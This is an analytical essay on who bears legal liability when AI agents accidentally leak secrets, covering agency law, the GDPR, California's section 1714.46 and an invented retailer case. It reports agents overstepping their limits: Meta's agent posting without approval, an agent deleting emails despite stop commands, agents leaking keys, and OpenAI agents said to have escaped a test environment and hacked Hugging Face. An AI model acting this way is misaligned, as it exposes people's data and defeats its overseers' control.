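# Liability and breach notification when an AI agent accidentally discloses secrets

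## How an AI agent discloses secrets by accident, and who is involved

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, file stores and databases. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and handle correspondence, and agents usually need access to confidential company files to do this work. An accidental disclosure happens when an agent releases a secret to someone not entitled to it, without an attacker interfering or anyone intending the release. A secret here means any information, such as a payroll file, a password or a price list, that its holder has a duty or a right to keep confidential, whether or not it concerns a person.

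After an accidental disclosure, someone may have to report it and someone has to bear the cost. This could be the deployer, the developer or the tool vendor. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work and decides what it may access. The developer is the company that trains and supplies the model the agent runs on. The tool vendor supplies a connector, application or service that the agent calls, such as the link between the agent and a company's email. Each of the three can blame the other two, because there is no hacker who is clearly at fault.

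### How an agent works through a task

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and generates more text, so it cannot open a file or send an email itself. A surrounding program does this for it. The program gives the model a block of text, called the context window, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools with the format for calling each one. When the model generates a call in that format (say, to the file-search tool with the word "invoice"), the program runs the call and adds the result to the context window. The model then generates its next step from the longer text, repeating until it produces a final answer. Sending an invoice might take four calls: search for the file, open it, look up the address and send the email.

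Data gets out through the contents of the agent's tool calls. The model writes the address, message and search phrase and chooses the attachment based on whatever is in its context window, and the program passes them to the tool. *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a blog post by the software company Docker, describes how this happens with access keys, the long passwords that one program uses to log in to another. An agent that has to connect a program to an outside service opens the project's settings file to learn what the key is called. The live key is then in the context window, and the agent can copy it into a configuration file or a saved code change because nothing at that step distinguishes the real key from a placeholder. A tool that only looks things up can also leak data, since a web search sends the search phrase to the search company.

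A deployer can instruct the agent not to share certain files, but the instruction is just more text in the agent's context window. It makes a forbidden call less likely, whereas a permission setting in the file store makes the call fail. The instruction can also be lost, because the window has a limited size and the program may compress earlier text into a summary during a long task. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script* describes how this happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. Yue had told an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest emails for deletion but delete none without approval. The inbox was so large that the program compressed the context, and the summary left out the instruction. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages while Yue sent it commands to stop. Nothing leaked, but an instruction not to share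 staff files could be lost in the same way.

Human employees rarely depend on one written order like this. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly told The Guardian that an engineer with two years in a job remembers which systems affect customers, while an agent has only what its instructions supply (Down, 2026, *Meta AI agent's instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees*). Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, which helps but creates another way for secrets to spread. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, lists the lack of compartments in an agent's memory among the threats that arise from authorised processing, separately from the threats that outsiders pose.

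### Four accidental routes

An AI agent sometimes discloses secrets by sending the right material to the wrong recipient. It may confuse two contacts with the same first name, or post private material on a public page. In September 2026, Corvin reported in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features.

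An agent can also send too much to the right recipient. Fetching a whole folder may complete a task as well as fetching one file, and the model may generate either call. In Udinmwen (2026), *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read every variable stored on the computer and leaked live passwords.

An AI agent with access to several systems can carry material from one context into another when it combines what it finds in them. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik runs a public website where AI agents publish assessments of current events. In *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, he recounts that one agent also had access to a cybersecurity firm's internal threat-intelligence platform. The agent found relevant analysis there and published a well-written assessment that correctly credited the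 source. Someone from the firm asked Olejnik to take it down, and he did. By his account, the agent worked as designed but had broader access than anyone had intended.

In the remaining route, the agent gives a person bad technical advice, the person follows it, and the change exposes confidential data to people who should not see it. The agent need not make any outgoing call that contains a secret. This route is the least obvious of the four and perhaps the most legally awkward, because a person acts between the agent's mistake and the exposure.

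Public reports are good evidence that AI agents accidentally disclose secrets outside the laboratory, but they don't reliably show how often. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, written for the data-security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) reviewed 7,246 public reports of AI incidents and counted 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation with no outside attacker. They classify 22 of these as exposure of data or secrets but give the figure as 18 later in the article, and their three categories add up to more than 188. The classification is also loose. They count the leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the work of an agent, while their colleague Eisner (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, attributes it to a developer's mistake. Halamish and Tokarev also believe that companies keep most such leaks quiet. That is plausible, but Cyera has a commercial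 interest in the claim because it sells protection against these leaks.

### The Meta incident of March 2026

The best-documented public case happened at Meta. The Information reported it from internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the answer should have gone only to the engineer. The answer was also wrong, and after an employee acted on it, Meta staff could see sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to view for about two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its scale.

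ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says the data was exposed for over two hours, while other reports say just under two. The reports also disagree about who exposed it, which matters more for assigning blame. ComplexDiscovery says the agent's own post exposed the data, while the other reports, and Meta, say an employee did so on the agent's advice. The advice was not the only cause. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* notes that Meta's internal report mentioned additional issues, which it did not specify.

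Meta said that "no user data was mishandled". According to *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026), the company also said that the data had not left Meta. A source told The Information that there was no evidence of anyone taking advantage of the access. Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question and that a human could have given the same bad advice. Clayton said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, because a footer on the post disclosed it and the employee's own reply in the thread showed that they knew. Clayton added that there would have been no incident if the engineer who followed the advice had known better or run other checks. The Verge responded that a human adviser might have tested the advice before sharing it.

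Both points seem fair, but the incident cannot show how several companies would divide the blame, because *Incident 1471* (2026), the case's entry in the public AI Incident Database, lists Meta as both developer and deployer of the agent. Most deployers did not develop the agent they use.

### Three parties and three bodies of law

A typical business buys its agent or assembles one from other companies' parts. The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, divides responsibility a little differently from the scheme of deployer, developer and tool vendor. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act gives separate duties to the provider of the model, the provider of the system that contains it, and the deployer. A developer that sells a finished agent is both kinds of provider, and a retailer that connects a model to its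 own email may count as a system provider. The paper also argues that agents widen the gaps in what each party knows. In the case of leaks, the developer can test how its model treats confidential files in general but never sees the retailer's folders, while the retailer knows its folders but cannot inspect the model. The tool vendor knows what its connector lets through, but perhaps little about the model or the folders.

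Three bodies of law bear on a leak, and each covers a different issue. One is breach-notification law, which requires an organisation to tell regulators, affected people or business partners about an exposure of protected data. An organisation that took every precaution may still have to notify. Each US state has its own statute, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in general in the EU and, in a separate version, in the UK. The GDPR gives the main duties to the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and lesser ones to the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The party that must notify may therefore not be the one whose product failed.

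Negligence law and many statutes require those who hold data to protect it with reasonable security, and carelessness is judged against that standard. ComplexDiscovery cites Article 32 of the GDPR, which calls for security measures appropriate to the risk. A leak does not by itself prove that the measures fell short. A court or regulator looks at what the organisation could have foreseen and what a precaution would have cost. Leaks by agents are becoming easier to foresee. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes a security vendor's simulated publishing task in which agents disclosed confidential material in 87 of 100 runs.

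An employer is also generally liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, however well the employer chose and supervised that employee. This is called vicarious liability. It still requires a wrong by the employee, unlike strict liability, where the injured party need not prove that anybody was careless. The word "agent" causes some confusion here, since in law an agent is a person with authority to act for another. Software is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it is unclear whether it can commit the kind of wrong for which an employer is liable. Gardhouse and colleagues list work on the legal position of artificial agents dating back to 2011, including proposals to treat algorithms like employees.

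### The retailer's invoice

An invented case makes it possible to put the same facts to each of these laws. A retailer has stores in California and Germany. It tells its AI agent to send a recruitment agency one invoice. The agent sends the email to the right address but attaches a whole folder, which contains:

- the names and social security numbers of 800 Californian staff
- the bank details of 400 German staff
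- two working access keys
- a supplier's confidential price list

The retailer's instructions to the agent forbade sharing staff files. A tool vendor's email connector gave the agent access to every folder by default. An hour after the disclosure, the agent emails the agency an apology. No employee of the retailer notices for nine days.

Eisner reports that a startup's agent revealed the details of a rival bid and then sent an apology without being told to. The similar apology from the retailer's agent matters because it put a written admission in the retailer's outbox within the hour, and no one there had read it.

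The retailer is the deployer, and another company developed the model. Both have points in their defence. The retailer gave a clear instruction, which the model's output violated. The developer supplied a general-purpose model and did not help choose which folders it could reach. The tool vendor's connector worked as designed, and the retailer could have narrowed the access. The folder's contents also matter, because the staff records concern people in two legal systems, while the keys and the price list do not concern any individual. It is unknown whether anyone at the recruitment agency opened the folder in those nine days.

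## The case for holding the deployer responsible

The deployer makes most of the decisions that come just before a leak. It chooses to use an agent, sets the task and connects the files, and it keeps the savings when the agent does work that a clerk used to do. Lawyers who would hold it responsible reason in one of two ways. Some treat the agent as a tool, so an email from the agent counts as an email from the deployer. On this view, a deployer that took every sensible precaution may owe nothing. Others compare the agent to an employee and would hold the deployer liable for the agent's mistakes however careful the deployer had been.

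### The agent as a tool

US courts often rely on the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), only a person can be a legal agent or a principal, the party for whom an agent acts. Section 1.04(5) limits "person" to individuals, organisations, government bodies and other entities with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Software has no such capacity, so the official comment classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated the malfunction.

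*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) also explains that an agency relationship begins when a principal wants someone to act on its behalf and under its control, and that person agrees, which software cannot do. In one of the paper's examples, a principal lets an agent spend up to $100 on a delivery and the agent spends $150. A human agent would owe the principal the extra $50, but a program has no money to repay it, so the loss has to fall on one of the people or companies involved.

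The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the US states, had already taken the tool view in its Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a law on electronic contracts and signatures that nearly every state has adopted. The official commentary calls an automated program a tool of the person who employs it, with no will of its own. But the drafters thought that programs able to act autonomously, and not just automatically, might appear within the Act's lifetime, and they left courts room to adapt. The Restatement's comment has a similar qualification in the words "at present". A deployer could argue that both texts describe software with preset rules and have little to do with an agent that chooses its own tool calls. This defence seems weak, because a claimant cannot sue the agent even if it is more than a tool.

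Under the tool view, an AI agent's act counts as the deployer's, but that alone doesn't make the deployer liable. If payroll software prints the wrong addresses on 500 payslips, the employer can't claim that the software sent them. An affected employee still has to show that sending them broke a duty, which could come from a contract, a statute or the ordinary duty to take care. To prove carelessness, the employee would need evidence of what people did, such as buying unreliable software or skipping a check that a sensible company would have made.

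The best-known decision to hold a deployer responsible, rather than its chatbot, is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims body. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

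Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers also considered whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and found that it had not. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

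The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards the decision as a small step from existing law and notes that earlier cases concerned people's liability for pre-programmed automated tools. The decision binds no court, and Air Canada gave no evidence of how its chatbot worked, so it contains little about software that chooses its own actions. It also concerned a false statement rather than a disclosed secret. But the decision's attribution of the chatbot's answer to the company carries over, so a company will struggle to deny responsibility for an email its agent sends.

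### Instructions and excuses under the GDPR

European data protection law reaches a similar result through the controller's duties. The AEPD treats an AI agent as one of the means a controller may choose, so using one does not change the controller's duties. To determine the roles of the other companies involved, the AEPD first considers what those roles would be without the agent, then accounts for any extra data use the agent introduces. For example, if an agent replaces an employee who booked business travel and uses the same booking services, the use of personal data stays the same. A company that supplies a whole agent as a service, and handles the controller's personal data in doing so, is a processor.

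The AEPD also expects the controller to map where the data goes and record each party's role. It lists, among other threats, an organisation trying to shift all responsibility onto the agent's users or human supervisors. It warns that letting an agent send email can put the confidentiality of personal data at risk.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, takes a similar line in *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* (2026), saying that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". This covers developers and integrators as well as deployers, so it gives only limited support for holding the deployer in particular responsible. The ICO also describes the report as its early thoughts, and lists the difficulty of deciding who is controller and who is processor along the supply chain as a new risk. It is more definite about poor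 implementation, and its examples include agents connected to databases that their tasks do not require and agents with no measures to control the further sharing of information. Neither document binds a court, but a court judging a leak would probably ask why a deployer had ignored them.

A deployer might try to combine two provisions of the GDPR. Article 29 forbids anyone acting under a controller's authority to handle personal data except on the controller's instructions. Article 82 entitles people to compensation for damage that an infringement causes, but Article 82(3) excuses a controller that proves it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. A deployer whose agent broke a clear rule could argue that it was not responsible for the event because it gave the right instruction and the agent disobeyed.

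The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument for human employees in *GP v juris* (2024), case C-741/21. Juris, a German company that runs a legal database, kept sending advertising to a customer, a lawyer who had objected to any such use of personal data. When the lawyer claimed compensation, juris replied that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might have failed to follow instructions. The court held that this was not enough to exempt juris from liability. Controllers must make sure that people under their authority follow instructions, and the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if a controller could escape liability merely by pointing to an employee's failure. To be excused, the controller must show that there was no causal link between any breach of its own duties and the damage.

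Article 29 concerns persons, so *juris* does not apply directly to an AI agent, but this seems unlikely to help the deployer. If an employee's failure to follow an instruction does not excuse the deployer, software's failure to follow one is surely no better an excuse, since there is no other person to blame. UK courts may take account of the ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

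The ruling removes an excuse, but a claim still requires an infringement. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), where shop staff handed a customer's papers to the wrong person, the same court held that such a mistake does not by itself prove inadequate security. So a deployer that can show it had appropriate safeguards may still avoid paying, even though the agent's email counts as the deployer's own.

### The agent as an employee

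Someone who wants the deployer to pay regardless of its safeguards needs a different doctrine. The obvious candidate is an employer's vicarious liability, usually called *respondeat superior* in the US. The claimant must first prove that the wrongdoer was an employee, which in US law depends mainly on whether the employer had the right to control how the work was done. The claimant must also prove that the employee committed a tort, meaning a wrong for which the law awards compensation, such as carelessly sending out a file, and did so within the scope of employment. A claimant who proves all this can recover full compensation from the employer.

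Most disputes in real cases are about whether the employee acted within the scope of employment. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, employees do so when they perform assigned work or do something subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Breaking a rule does not usually put an employee outside the scope. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had ordered its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. A driver disobeyed and damaged a rival's bus. The company had to pay because the driver was still doing its business, though badly. Similarly, an order not to share staff files would do little to protect an employer from liability.

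The reasons for this rule do not depend on the employer being at fault. The business profits from the work, so it should bear the cost of the accidents that usually come with it. It can insure against them and spread the cost over its customers. Because it pays for every accident, it also has a reason to look for precautions that no judge would think of. These reasons seem to apply equally to a company that replaces clerks with AI agents.

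Anat Lior argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) that the relationship of principal and agent fits AI better than other analogies, such as products, animals and electronic persons. The people or companies behind an AI system would then be strictly liable for its accidents under *respondeat superior*. Samir Chopra and Laurence White had argued earlier, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), that the law could treat software as a legal agent without making it a legal person. They pointed to Roman law, in which slaves were not persons but could still make contracts for their masters.

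Chopra and White developed their theory mainly for contracts, where agency law gives the principal some protection. If an agent signs a deal without authority, and the other side had no good reason to believe it had authority, the principal can refuse to be bound. The principal cannot undo a leak this way, because the recipient has already read the file. Comparing an AI agent to an employee is therefore harsher on deployers in leak cases than in the shopping examples common in the literature.

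Much of tort law asks what a person intended, but Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think it is a mistake to look for intentions in software. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they propose holding the people and companies that design and use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care. They add that a company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one. The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made the same comparison in a June 2026 essay, after a German court held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries. They argue that a company that hired human writers for its summaries would be liable for their inaccuracies, and that using AI should not change this (quoted in Willison, *42 posts tagged “law”*).

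### An employee with a grudge

*WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), a UK Supreme Court case about leaked staff records, tests how far the employee comparison reaches. The supermarket chain had given Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor, the payroll data of its whole workforce to pass to its outside auditors. He did so, but he held a grudge over an earlier disciplinary matter, and he secretly kept a copy and put the records of nearly 100,000 colleagues on a file-sharing website. More than 9,000 of them sued. The trial judge found that Morrisons' own security failings had not caused the leak, so the claim depended on vicarious liability.

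The lower courts held Morrisons liable, but the Supreme Court reversed them. The test in English law is whether the wrong was so closely connected with the tasks given to the employee that it can fairly count as done in the course of employment. The court held that the opportunity Skelton's job gave him was not enough. Lord Reed distinguished an employee who is furthering the employer's business, "however misguidedly", from one who is pursuing a private aim. Skelton was carrying out a vendetta against Morrisons.

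The employer won in *Morrison*, but the court's reasoning supports holding most deployers liable. An AI agent that attaches the wrong folder has no private aim and is doing the task it was given, though in a misguided way. The agent at Meta that posted its answer on the forum without approval was likewise answering the question that the engineer had given it. The court also held that the UK's data protection statute of the time did not exclude vicarious liability, so an employer could be liable for an employee's breach of that statute as well as for ordinary torts.

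The English and American tests would be harder to apply to agents that stray far from their task. Both rely on what the employee was trying to do, and Ayres and Balkin argue that software has no intentions to examine. A court might instead ask whose purposes the agent's actions served, judged from outside, or how far they were from the assignment. Neither question has a settled answer, though an accidental disclosure during an ordinary office task should not often raise them.

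### Who committed the wrong?

A more basic problem with the employee view is that only a person can owe a duty and break it. If a clerk carelessly emails a staff file, the employer is liable because the clerk has committed a tort, but if software does the same, there seems to be no tort to attribute to the employer. Under the Restatement's definition of a person, a program cannot be an employee either.

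Courts have sometimes held an employer liable for an act even though the employee could not be sued for it. In *Schubert v August Schubert Wagon Company* (1928), a man driving carelessly at work injured his wife. Spouses in New York could not then sue each other, but the state's highest court let her sue his employer. Benjamin Cardozo reasoned in the court's opinion that the husband's driving was still wrongful even though he was immune. The case only partly supports holding a deployer liable for its software, however, because the husband did owe his wife a duty of care, which the law merely refused to enforce.

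Courts can fill this gap by judging the conduct, regardless of the status of whatever carried it out. A court can ask whether a careful clerk, given the same task and files, would have sent that email. If not, the email fell below the standard and the deployer is responsible for it. Ryan Abbott proposed a similar test in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), which would shift attention from how a machine was designed to what it did. The test is familiar, and claimants could prove their case from the email itself without learning anything about the model.

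This proposal is reasonable, but it would require courts to change the doctrine. They would be holding a deployer liable for an act that was nobody's tort, even though all of its own people had been careful. Courts do impose strict liability in some fields, such as defective products and dangerous animals, but they tend to do so openly and for stated reasons. Vicarious liability is also not equally strict everywhere. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer can escape liability for an employee's tort by proving that it took proper care in selecting and supervising the employee. Under that rule, a careful deployer in Germany could avoid tort liability even if the court treated its agent exactly like an employee.

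### California's bar on the autonomy defence

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems the better description.

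The section creates no new right to sue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, explains that claimants must still prove every element of their case. It found no example of a defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully. Its one example of an attempt is *Moffatt*, but it relies on a BBC report that attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. The phrase was Rivers's description of what the airline's argument implied.

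TechNet, an industry association, objected that California's AB 316 risked creating strict liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) rejects this objection because the bill does not change the basis of liability. The committee views AI systems as tools, so the question in any lawsuit is which people or companies should be responsible. California has therefore adopted the tool view rather than the employee view.

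TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that a court might read the original bill as excluding all evidence about the AI system. In response, the Senate added subsection (c), which a later analysis by the California Legislature describes as a clarification. Under that subsection, defendants can still raise every other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

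These exceptions leave the deployer several arguments in a leak case. It could try to show that the recipient already had the information, so the email caused no harm, or argue that nobody could have foreseen such a leak. It could also blame the developer for a model that ignores instructions, or the tool vendor for a connector that opens every folder, and ask the court to reduce its own share of responsibility. It cannot assign a share to the agent, because an agent is presumably neither a person nor an entity.

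The section is least clear on foreseeability. The Assembly committee's analysis, written before the amendment, quotes the Assembly's judiciary committee as expecting the bill to bar the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the enacted text expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. Courts will have to distinguish the forbidden defence that the agent acted by itself from the similar but permitted argument that nobody could have predicted what it would do. The second argument should weaken in leak cases as reports of accidental disclosures accumulate. The Assembly committee also asked whether owners of a rogue AI would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties, like a human employee on private business. The section does not mention that claim, and a court could well treat it as a version of the forbidden defence.

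A lawsuit filed on 29 September 2026 relies on the section. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California state court after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents forced their way in, so this was not an accidental disclosure, but the legal question is still relevant. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the group's claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

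According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges a violation of California's computer crime law, which covers those who access a system "knowingly and without permission". It cites section 1714.46 to counter the expected defence that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. That section bars the defence, but the claimant must still prove the knowledge that the computer crime law requires. LASST seems to have anticipated this, since Lotz reports that it also accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* also emphasises this allegation. A claimant might try to avoid proving what employees or officers knew by arguing that the company knew whatever the agent knew, but that is harder to establish.

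The suit may end without a ruling on section 1714.46. LASST was not the victim of the break-in. It sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show its own injury, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public about the incident. It seeks court orders restricting OpenAI's conduct, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the same incident. The LASST complaint describes OpenAI as both developer and deployer of the agents, so even a complete victory for LASST would not show how a court would divide responsibility between a deployer and a separate model developer.

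### Liability without access to the model

Unlike OpenAI, most deployers can neither inspect nor repair the model, which is their best objection to both views. A retailer that licenses a model cannot find out why it attached a folder or retrain it not to do so again. The developer can at least try. Testing in advance helps only so much. The AEPD concedes in its guidance that the same input can lead an agent to very different sequences of actions over time, which weakens prior audits and tests, and that errors nobody can reproduce are hard to fix. Many economists and lawyers think liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and that is hardly the deployer when the fault is in the model.

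An English vicarious liability case gives this objection some support. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured someone. The stevedores told him what to lift, but the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because it had kept control over how he worked the crane. A deployer might argue that it is in the stevedores' position, because it tells the agent which invoice to send while the developer's training determines how the agent does so. Even if an AI agent is like an employee, it may be like one on loan, so the comparison does not by itself settle whether the deployer or the developer is the employer.

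The usual answer is that an employer cannot inspect or repair a clerk's mind either, and that vicarious liability depends instead on control over the work. The deployer has a lot of that control. It can limit the agent to a few folders, require a person to approve attachments, switch to another model or have a person do the job instead. The ICO's report found that such choices, including which data and tools an agent can access, affect how data protection law applies. The AEPD tells controllers whose use of agents could seriously affect people to gather evidence beyond the formal paperwork, by running tests and studying incidents at other organisations. A deployer that compensates the victims may also be able to recover some of the money from the developer.

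The case for holding the deployer responsible is strongest when the secret leaked through a channel that the deployer could have blocked. It is convincing for a company that assembles its own agent and chooses its permissions. It is less so for a small business that buys a finished product with few settings and no way to see what the agent will open. That business still chose to use the product, but it may have had little else it could do differently.

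### The retailer under each view

The retailer with stores in California and Germany could have blocked its agent's access to the staff records, because that access came through a default setting of the email connector.

If the agent is treated as a tool, its email and its apology both count as the retailer's, although it is less clear that the apology means the retailer knew about the leak. For the 400 German staff, the retailer is the controller, and under *juris* its order not to share staff files would not excuse it. It would have to defend its safeguards, and the open access matches the ICO's example of a poor implementation. The 800 Californian staff would have to prove carelessness, and the open access would be their best evidence. Section 1714.46 would stop the retailer from arguing that the agent acted alone, but it could still argue that the developer and the tool vendor should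 bear part of the blame.

If the agent is treated as an employee, the claimants could ignore the connector. The agent made its mistake while carrying out its assigned task of sending the invoice, so the leak falls within the scope of employment even though the retailer had forbidden it. A careful clerk would not have attached 1,200 people's records to an invoice, and that would be enough to make the retailer liable if a court accepted that software can be judged as a clerk would be.

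The supplier whose price list was in the folder may not need either theory. If the retailer had agreed by contract to keep the list confidential, the supplier could sue for breach, and the retailer would normally be liable even if no one had been careless.

The choice between the two views would matter more if the retailer had been more careful. Suppose it had given the agent only the folders it needed for invoicing, tested it on several hundred invoices and installed a filter to catch social security numbers, but one email with staff records got through anyway. The Californian staff would win on the employee view, but they would probably lose on the tool view because they could not show that anyone at the retailer had been careless.

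## The case for holding the model developer responsible

Unlike the retailer in the invented case, the developer can change the model itself. Before release, it can run the model through thousands of simulated office tasks, count how often a confidential file reaches the wrong person, and adjust the training. Normally nobody else can change the model, but some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that training produces), which lets skilled customers alter them too.

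The developer can also see a pattern that no single customer would notice. Suppose a model leaks something in one task out of 10,000, and 5,000 businesses each give it 1,000 tasks a month. Each business has a leak about once every ten months and may attribute it to bad luck. Together they have 500 leaks a month, and a training change that halves the rate would prevent 250 of them without any customer doing anything. If liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, this is a strong reason to choose the developer.

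This argument is weakest in assuming that the developer knows its model's leak rate. Outsiders can measure something similar, as a security vendor did with its simulated publishing task. But one simulation is weak evidence of how often an agent will leak secrets in a retailer's invoices, and developers may hear about real leaks only when customers report them. A claimant would need the developer's own test results, and in the US would usually have to get them through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. A developer that had run no tests could still be liable, because a court would also consider what it should have known.

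US courts have not squarely decided how agency law applies to AI agents. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Venable, suggests that courts may apply existing doctrines such as negligence and product liability, both of which can make the developer liable. Experts interviewed for Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* thought the company that created the agent was the most obvious defendant, though claimants might also sue the deployer, and the defendants might then sue each other. In California, section 1714.46 stops both developers and deployers from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

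### Negligent design

In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it did less than a careful developer would have done, and that this caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. The retailer's staff have no contract with the developer, but New York's highest court ruled in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916) that a negligence claim doesn't require one, and other states followed. Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wheel on his car collapsed. Buick argued that it owed him nothing because it had sold the car to a dealer. Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it can expect to use its product, if carelessness in making it would put them in danger.

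A developer could also cite *MacPherson* in its defense. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and the court held Buick liable for failing to inspect the wheel. Cardozo declined to decide whether an injured person could sue the maker of a part. A developer would compare itself to the wheel's maker and the retailer to Buick.

Carelessness is harder to prove than a duty of care. The claimant would have to name something the developer should have done, such as more training in handling confidential material or a release test that this model would have failed, and show that it would probably have prevented the leak. Pointing to a newer model that leaks less is not enough, because the improvement may not have been available when the older one was released. There is also no accepted leak rate above which a careful developer would hold a model back.

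Secrets pose a further difficulty because whether a disclosure is a mistake depends on the deployer's contracts and relationships. The developer never sees these, and they reach the model only through its context window. Sending the payroll file, for example, is right if the recipient is the company's accountant and wrong if it is a recruitment agency. Training can make a model more cautious in general, but then the agent stops to ask about harmless files, which many customers would dislike. The developer's defence is much weaker where the deployer's instructions named the secret, as the retailer's did, because a developer can train and test a model to follow explicit instructions without knowing anything about the customer.

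Even a careless developer may owe nothing if the loss is purely financial. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. Courts disagree on whether the same rule bars claims by people whose data has leaked.

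### Failure to warn

Even if nobody had a better model to offer, a claimant could argue that the developer should have told customers about the leaks. The claimant must prove that the developer knew or should have known of the risk, that it gave no adequate warning, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm.

The staff do not choose what the agent can open, so the warning has to reach the deployer. In *Webb v. Special Electric Company* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court accepted that a supplier can sometimes rely on a business customer to warn people further down the supply chain. But the supplier must have warned the customer adequately, or sold to one that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. Everyone knows that AI makes mistakes, but it is much less obvious that every deployer knows an agent may ignore an order about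 staff files.

Current contract terms do not clearly fill this gap. Anthropic's terms for schools and its older customer terms both make the customer responsible for judging, before using or sharing outputs, whether they suit its purpose and where a person should review them. The same clause warns that factual statements may be false or out of date, but a customer could read it carefully without learning that an agent told to send one file may send forty.

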